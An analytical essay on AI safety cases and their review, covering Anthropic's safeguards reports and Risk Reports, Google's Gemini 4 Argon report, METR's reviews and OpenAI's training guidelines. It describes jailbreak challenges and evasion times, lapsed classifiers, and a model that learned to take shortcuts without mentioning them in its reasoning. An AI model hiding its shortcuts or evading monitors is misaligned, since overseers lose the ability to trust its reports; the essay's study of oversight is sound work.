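Small doubts add up, as they did for the five assumptions behind the cyber template. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of five independent claims can be only 77% confident that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 95% confident overall, the reviewer would need about 99% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components and found that each would need 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall. When they gave the components illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90%, overall confidence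 fell to 17%. A complete safety case would have many more components.

Claims in a safety case are rarely independent. Capability scores, red-team results and outside tests may all depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of five claims if this assumption holds, but only 90% confident that it does. If the argument fails without the assumption, overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%. If the five figures already allow for doubt about the assumption, multiplying them counts that doubt five times, and the right answer could be as high as 95%. The reviewer should therefore list the shared assumption as a separate claim and estimate confidence in the others assuming it holds.

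A more cautious rule is to add the doubts. If five claims each carry a 5% doubt, the doubts add up to 25%, so the chance that all five claims hold is at least 75%. This lower bound holds even if the claims are not independent, because the chance that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it assumes independence. But the bound soon becomes useless. In their fragment, the doubts add up to more than 100%, which puts the bound below zero.

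Shared weaknesses matter more when a developer relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both. If the same jailbreak defeats both, as many as 10% get through. The developer can check for this overlap by measuring how often both classifiers miss the same request.

These calculations can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that states ten assumptions gets a lower figure than one that states five and leaves the rest unstated. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons, such as which of two arguments is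 stronger or where more work would help most.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, complete by March 2005, had missed this danger. It had taken nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

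Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, reported in October 2009 that the work on the Nimrod's safety case was "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. People assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he adds that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated.

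A list of defeaters would be useless if a developer could release a model while serious ones were unresolved. The developer could also come to think its model is "safe anyway" after a year without a disaster, although even ten such years would provide little evidence about the risk.

The Nimrod Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The accident is therefore a reason to avoid poor safety cases, and some evidence that careful ones are useful. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, obscure language and audits that checked only the process. He recommended keeping the method but renaming the documents "Risk Cases", making them much shorter and giving front-line staff a major role.

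Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces or their regulator, rather than industry, to write safety cases. An AI developer is in the position of the Nimrod's manufacturer, so this recommendation doesn't support AI companies writing their own, though they could misread it that way. The closer equivalent would be a regulator or a large customer writing the case, with help from people who use the model every day.

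### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has the more basic objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so its writers start from the conclusion. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, attributes this objection to her along with two others, that developers write safety cases too late to influence the design and that they treat them as paperwork.

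The 2025 laboratory trial shows how such a bias might work. It found no statistically significant effect from AI, but it did not rule out that AI had more than doubled novices' chances. A team looking for either reassurance or danger could truthfully report only the result that suited it.

People who work on safety cases take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms but call this one credible. According to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

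Leveson (2014) prefers prescribed processes, and argued in the email discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that a company that must follow one does not get to choose which evidence to show the regulator. This is an advantage, but the people who write the process may also be biased, and a fixed set of tests can quickly become outdated, as the UK's cyber ranges did in 2026. An outside body could instead choose some of the tests, update them and require that every result be reported, while leaving the developer to argue what the results mean.

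Another reply from defenders of safety cases is to assign people to disagree, as OpenAI does by requiring a dissent report. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which prosecution and defence correct each other's biases. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset. But the comparison with a trial holds only if both sides can see the evidence. An outside challenger who has two weeks and a selection of test results is at a severe disadvantage against a developer with full access.

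Another reply is to write an argument that the system is dangerous. In the same email discussion, Squair (2014) said that safety cases would be more trustworthy with "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more so if they argued that the system was unsafe. In the worked example, a second team could look for the most plausible way the uplift could exceed $3 million a year, and two extra attempts a year would be enough. The developer would then have to answer a specific scenario, which is harder than defending its own best estimate.

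Independent authors would have less reason to favour release, but they may not know the system well. The Nimrod's operators knew things that the people who wrote its safety case never asked about. It is probably better for staff who know the model to write the case and for independent reviewers to decide which defeaters are closed. Outsiders can also publish their own judgement, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

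In Hawkins's method, the people writing a safety case look for reasons each new level of claims might be wrong, and deal with them before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the result. This makes a team less likely to discover a basic flaw only when the release date is near. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how to apply the method, but not whether it reduces bias.

### The critique from safety engineering

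In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers had borrowed the name of safety cases but neglected much of the method. They point out that the usual reason for adopting safety cases is their long use in dangerous industries. If AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use, that experience is no reason to trust them.

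The reasoning is sound, but the experience is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2020, Habli wrote with Alexander and Hawkins that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor. A departure from established practice may therefore be a mistake or an improvement, so each one needs its own assessment.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system goes out of use. This is only half true of the example by Clymer and colleagues, which includes continuous testing and repairs after release but almost nothing about how the developer should train the model. Removing information about weapons from the training data, for instance, could reduce the danger even if someone later stole the weights.

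Feakins and colleagues also observe that aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions, not merely because they don't crash in tests. The comparison is limited because engineers can calculate how a wing will behave, while AI developers can't predict a model's abilities nearly as well from how they trained it. So AI safety cases will have to rely more on tests for now. OpenAI's September 2026 publication on safety cases for training suggests developers are beginning to look at earlier stages too.

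A second complaint is that AI researchers pay too little attention to identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. Safety engineers list the hazards first and track each one in a log, whereas AI safety cases tend to start from a few catastrophic capabilities. Clymer and colleagues' example supports this criticism. In it, the only evidence for the claim that the model can push risk above the limit through just one pathway is "Expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results." That may be enough for an illustration, but a reviewer of a real case would need to see which other pathways the experts considered and why they dismissed them.

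The York researchers also find errors in how AI safety cases set out arguments. The cyber template links evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already shown why this matters by filling in the missing steps. The claim turned out to depend on detecting a new kind of attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and taking the model offline within one more. Past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, so filling in the steps exposed a serious defeater.

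The critique is less convincing about "risk cases". A 2024 proposal by Clymer and co-authors would have these reviewed alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object because the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But Haddon-Cave's Risk Case was meant to replace the safety case and focus attention on managing risk. The AI proposal is for a second document that argues the opposite side, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against it.

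Feakins and colleagues offer their own safety argument, which is broader than most AI examples. It covers biological and other weapons, deceptive models, and controls during development, deployment and later use. However, their top-level claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and they do not specify the users, period or risk limit to which it applies. In their example of reducing the weapons risk, a developer adds two kinds of safety training, but they do not estimate how much risk remains. Established methods can organise this evidence, but they do not provide a risk limit or an estimate of the remaining risk.

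Their most useful suggestion may be a British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the worked example, the uplift of $2.4 million a year is below the $3 million limit, so the model passes. Suppose the developer could spend $200,000 a year to make evasion take twice as long as the work, which would cut the uplift to $0.8 million. The developer could skip this improvement under a fixed limit, but would have to make it under the British rule.

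## What companies have published and what reviewers found

To judge a published assessment, readers can check whether the developer makes a precise claim, sets a risk limit, estimates how much misuse to expect, and measures the effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They can also check whether the developer has a plan for safeguards that fail and has said what would make it revise the assessment.

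Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early document with enough detail to examine as a safety case. Anthropic published this redacted copy of an internal report in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic does not call the report a safety case, but it contains a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. In a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it might switch the protections off if Opus 4 turned out to fall below the threshold.

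### "Significant obstacles" in place of a risk limit

Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company interpreted this as a duty to find the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It counted only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. It rejected stricter interpretations, which would have required it to block even unlikely paths or make its safeguards 100% effective, because it judged that the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

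Anthropic reasonably rejected perfection as the standard, since no safeguards are 100% effective. But a numerical risk limit would fall between perfection and "significant obstacles", and Anthropic did not set one, arguing that nobody could base figures for this risk on solid real-world statistics. It could have reflected that uncertainty in a wide estimate and still set a limit. Without one, a reviewer who thinks the obstacles are too small can only argue about the word "significant". Anthropic also published its reading of the standard together with its evidence for having met it, so outsiders cannot tell which came first.

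Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out alone, but "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis because it thought them less likely. It published no estimate of how many people would attempt misuse. It also kept the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging anyone, so outsiders can't check whether the assumption of weeks or months fits the weapons Anthropic had in mind.

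### Evidence from a different classifier

The most informative evidence on evasion came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. Even people who had already answered seven questions spent at least three more hours of active effort on the last one, so a "universal" method still took work to apply to a new question.

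Anthropic ran the challenge on a different system from the one it released. The classifiers in the challenge were larger and allowed more false alarms, and Anthropic warned that the production version might be less robust. The challenge also covered a different subject from the classifiers on Opus 4, which at first covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic tried to close this gap with automated tests of the system it was about to release. The system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that staff had made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This comparison is useful because Anthropic ran the same attacks against both systems. But the attacks were all already known, and people looking for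 a new jailbreak will try things that no such test contains.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make answers worse. On seven of the eight chemical questions, the jailbroken answers that passed averaged between 59% and 75% of the unsafeguarded model's score. On the other question they scored slightly higher, 4.8 points against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the difference partly reflects where they stopped trying, and somebody building a weapon would have a reason to continue.

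### A jailbreak on one day in five to ten

Anthropic considered the most important threat to be a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected effective jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This estimate is the closest thing in the document to a number that later events could prove wrong.

Suppose that in the worked example, a public jailbreak removed all protection on some days and the safeguards worked normally on the rest. The uplift would be $2.88 million if this happened on one day in ten (about 36 days a year) and $3.36 million if it happened on one day in five (73 days). The limit is $3 million a year, so the model would pass at the low end of Anthropic's range and fail at the high end.

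The timing of the gaps matters as much as their total length. A misuser who needs steady help over two months would get little from 36 scattered days, unless they saved up their questions, but a great deal from a single stretch of five weeks. Anthropic's evidence on repairs suggests that short gaps should be more common. Its staff could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though releasing it might take days. In an experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but raised false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. However, Anthropic expected deeper flaws to take weeks or months to repair, and one such flaw could use up a whole year's allowance.

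The estimate also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is at most $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. A buyer on the black market might pay more, and the company said it would watch for this.

Anthropic listed six other ways for a misuser to get sustained help:

- finding a private jailbreak
- obtaining one from somebody else
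- exploiting a trusted user's exemption
- stealing the model's weights
- using a stolen copy that a thief had made available
- asking questions that look harmless

It called each of these unlikely but did not estimate their combined probability. If each independently had a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one happening that year would be 26%.

The document is strongest on how the argument would be kept up to date. Anthropic promised to review it at least once a year, and to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken it. It would also review the same considerations before releasing a significantly different model, a new product or a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy required it to specify in advance the evidence that would show risk was within the accepted range, but it listed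 things to monitor without giving trigger values. It could have based a trigger on its own forecast, for example by promising to reopen the case if public jailbreaks were available on more than one day in five.

### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next major documents were its Risk Reports, which each cover several models and kinds of risk. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic kept part of the structure of the 2025 argument. One part covered how available universal jailbreaks were and how the company fixed them, and another covered other ways to get help. The second report came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the second report's three broad subjects as misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyber attacks by customers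 are not among them, although Anthropic had said in June that Fable 5 could cause serious damage in that field without safeguards.

The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, looks most like a safety case. Anthropic divides it into eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. In plainer words, the third runs as follows:

- Claim 3: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
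  - 3.1: Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
  - 3.2: Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
  - 3.3: The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
  - 3.4: Tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the sub-claims is as strong as the main claim. Together they could still support it if they were independent, but evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of the section, could undermine several at once. Numbering the sub-claims makes this kind of weakness easy to find. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the section on chemical and biological weapons is less formalised, so a critic has to reconstruct the argument before testing it.

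### Eleven months without classifiers

The most serious finding about misuse was that a safeguard had been off for almost a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make a known weapon. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

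In the 2025 document, Anthropic wrote that it expected periods without working classifiers to be rare, but worse than periods with a universal jailbreak. It also promised to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. The gap opened that same month. The promised tests could not reveal it unless they included the contractor platforms, and even the February Risk Report left those platforms out.

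Once Anthropic knew of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

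This evidence is reassuring, but it could miss misuse by someone hired as a red-teamer. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance in that role. Their requests would have been among the red-teaming transcripts, most of which staff did not read. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Short conversations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges and could have spread a long project over many chats.

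A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

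Anthropic responded by raising its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade and points out that neither of the two ratings that got worse rose above "low". The change is honest, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But the ratings have no numbers attached, so readers cannot tell whether the discovery doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by fifty, or how much further the risk would have to rise to reach "medium". Anthropic concluded more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

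### A threshold that moved

For novel weapons, Anthropic still argues that its models lack the dangerous capability, but it has changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give these attackers significant uplift, but says that they do not meet the new threshold. When it assessed Mythos 5, Anthropic called its conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift.

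Helping someone significantly seems much the same as giving them significant uplift, so the models may well have crossed the old threshold. The new wording is reasonable if a shortage of experts is the main limit on developing novel weapons, because a model that assists experts without replacing them would leave that shortage in place. But it could still speed up the work of existing experts, some of whom work for states. A company that rewrites a threshold when its models are close to it should report the result under both versions.

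### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon follows the order of the company's framework. Judging by its table of contents, the section on CBRN weapons has a threat model, an assessment against the CCL, a much shorter assessment against the lower TCL, outside testing and a conclusion. The section on cyber attacks is similar but has no TCL assessment.

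Eight pages then cover safeguards. They separate coverage (whether the safeguards respond to the whole range of harmful requests) from robustness (how well they withstand jailbreaks). The distinction is useful because a classifier could be very hard to trick on the topics it detects but miss others completely. Google has coverage tests for cyber and all four CBRN categories, but the robustness headings mention only cyber, chemical and biological harm. A robustness section also rates the severity of each jailbreak, which should distinguish isolated failures from universal jailbreaks.

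Google's framework requires a safety case and a residual risk assessment for a model at a critical capability level (CCL), but none of the published report's headings on misuse refers to either. Its conclusion on safeguards takes up about a page. The report therefore looks like a summary of the evidence. If Google needed a safety case, it has presumably shared it only with the people who approve releases.

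Google's section on loss of control, by contrast, has a part called "Key assumptions". Anthropic also sets out its argument about misaligned models more fully than its argument about weapons. The need for secrecy explains some of this difference, because revealing exactly which steps towards a weapon a company worries about might help an attacker. But it does not explain why a company would withhold its risk limit or how many days it allows for repairs.

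*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This affects how to read the report's section on deliberate underperformance, because a developer that checks for underperformance by reading a model's reasoning should also show that training has not taught the model to leave things out.

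### What METR concluded, and about which risk

METR has examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment, apparently more closely than any outsider has examined its argument about misuse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

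The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's top-level claim was right, but they did not accept most of the argument for it. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

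This kind of agreement is soon out of date, because the next model may be more capable. It also doesn't extend to biological misuse. Anthropic already accepts that its models could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon, so for this risk it cannot use the reason that most reassured METR. Its safety case for known weapons has to rest on safeguards, which the contractor platforms had lacked for eleven months.

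The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, made a similar criticism when Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the misalignment section. According to The Next Web, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident when an abstracted account was possible. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer of a report on Anthropic's models, but its criticisms are more credible because they go against the company's interest.

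Some secrecy is unavoidable, above all in biology. A reviewer with full access can still state publicly whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower without revealing the evidence itself, as METR did.

METR has also reviewed the sections on automated research in both Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In two of the three reviews, METR broadly accepted the risk rating but doubted something the company had used to reach or qualify it.

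None of these reviews covers the argument about chemical and biological weapons, so METR's agreement that other risks were low is not evidence that misuse risk is low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not asked for one when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more generally that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra is writing about loss of control, where the science is young. The complaint is only partly fair for misuse, because outsiders could check measurements of evasion time and Anthropic's forecast about jailbreak availability. The table applies the six questions to two documents from Anthropic and one from Google. The Google entries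 are based on the report's section headings.

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 report (May 2025) | Anthropic, Risk Report on weapons (August 2026) | Google, Gemini 4 Argon report (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Partly: "significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths | Partly: "low" risk for known weapons, below the threshold for novel ones | A conclusion for each kind of misuse |
| Risk limit | Absent | A rating in words | No heading |
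| Estimate of misuse | Absent in public | A search of past exchanges on contractor platforms | Threat models, but no heading for the number of attempts |
| Evasion cost | At least 33 hours, for an older classifier | A part on jailbreak availability in the February edition | Robustness tests for cyber, chemical and biological harm |
| Plan for failed safeguards | Repairs in 1 to 10 days, or months for deep flaws | Accounts of two failures and the response | Monitoring and action against accounts |
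| Trigger for updating | Yearly, and within 30 days of a material change, but no trigger values | A new report every three to six months | In the framework, with no heading here |
| What may exist only in private | Details of the threat models, arrangements for partners' platforms | Evidence redacted from the internal version | The safety case, if the model needed one |

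## Deciding whether deployment may go ahead

Once staff have written a safety case, a person or committee with authority over the release has to judge it. They can approve the release, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse.

In the worked example, the uplift is $2.4 million a year against a limit of $3 million, so a reviewer who trusts the inputs would approve. Another reviewer might suspect that people will make 15 attempts a year, which is more than the 12.5 at which the estimate reaches the limit, and ask for a terrorism researcher's opinion before deciding. If that would take months, the reviewer could allow the developer to release the model to verified users in the meantime. Refusal makes sense if no evidence the developer could gather soon would bring the estimate below the limit.

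A condition of approval works only if it names a measurement and a consequence. For example, "block biological questions if a public jailbreak still works after seven days" gives grounds to restrict the model later, but "monitor jailbreaks closely" does not. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, a reviewer who cannot decide should withhold approval.

### Who decides inside the company

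Google DeepMind's framework does not give the membership or voting rule of the governance function that approves external releases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for its revenue.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, request further tests, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The company's leadership then decides whether to deploy. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a launch over safety concerns. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control only over safety and security decisions after the company restructured.

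For training runs, OpenAI has proposed something stricter. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results.) It called full safety cases an aspiration. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the procedure:

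1. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
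4. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff start a plan to pause every affected run.

The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

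Giving each reviewer a veto stops more flawed cases than a majority vote, but it also blocks more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case. If they judge independently, vetoes stop 87.5% of flawed cases and 27% of sound ones, while a majority vote stops 50% and 3%. Vetoes are the better rule if a wrong approval could kill thousands of people and a wrong refusal would only delay deployment by a few weeks. However, three colleagues who read the same documents are unlikely to judge independently, so the real gain from vetoes is probably smaller.

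### What would carry over from training to deployment

OpenAI's guidelines cover training, where the main worry is that a model will misbehave or escape its test environment. They do not cover releases to customers. Currently, one senior reviewer could stop a training run, but the company's leaders could release a model against the advice of their advisory group.

The dissent report would carry over most easily. In a misuse case, its author would need to know about biology or cyber crime. Whoever approves the release would then have two estimates of the risk instead of one.

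Vetoes would carry over too, but different people would hold them. A head of research and a chief scientist know how the company trained the model, but may not know how hard it is to grow a pathogen or how criminals buy accounts. At least one veto should therefore go to a specialist in the threat.

The automatic pause is harder to apply to deployment. Under the guidelines, a training run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company loses some computing time and can resume from a saved copy, whereas shutting down a product cuts off every customer. A developer could instead block only the type of request that caused the alert until someone responds. But stopping a product does not take back answers that misusers already have, so approval before a release should be at least as demanding as approval before a training run.

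### The terms for outside assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a substitute for publishing sensitive information, with evaluators seeing the private evidence and publishing reasoned conclusions about the risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

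| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only internally |
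| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the company's power to redact. Anthropic gives less access and more limited publication rights to its other evaluators, including SecureBio, whose work bears most directly on biological misuse.

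The terms at OpenAI are known mostly from the assessors' own accounts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a restriction that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

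In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

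An outside assessor can have good access to evidence that the public does not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, though they know how much is missing.

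The published terms do not give any of these assessors a vote on a release. Transluce may influence releases through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted findings and can delay a launch. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on whether its classifiers would stop someone who wants to make a weapon.

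### What the law demands

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, and to assess and reduce that risk, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds that requirement for companies that sign it. Signatories must define in advance what would make each risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and proceed only if each risk and the overall risk meet that standard (Commitment 4). They must then explain in a Model Report why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions it would stop being so (Measure 7.2). This explanation amounts to a safety case, though the Code does not call it one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's minimum standard well beyond current industry practice.

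According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must give the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before they place the model on the market. The Code lets a company acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can release a model while officials are still reading it. But under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can later require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

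Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip these tests if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or if the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

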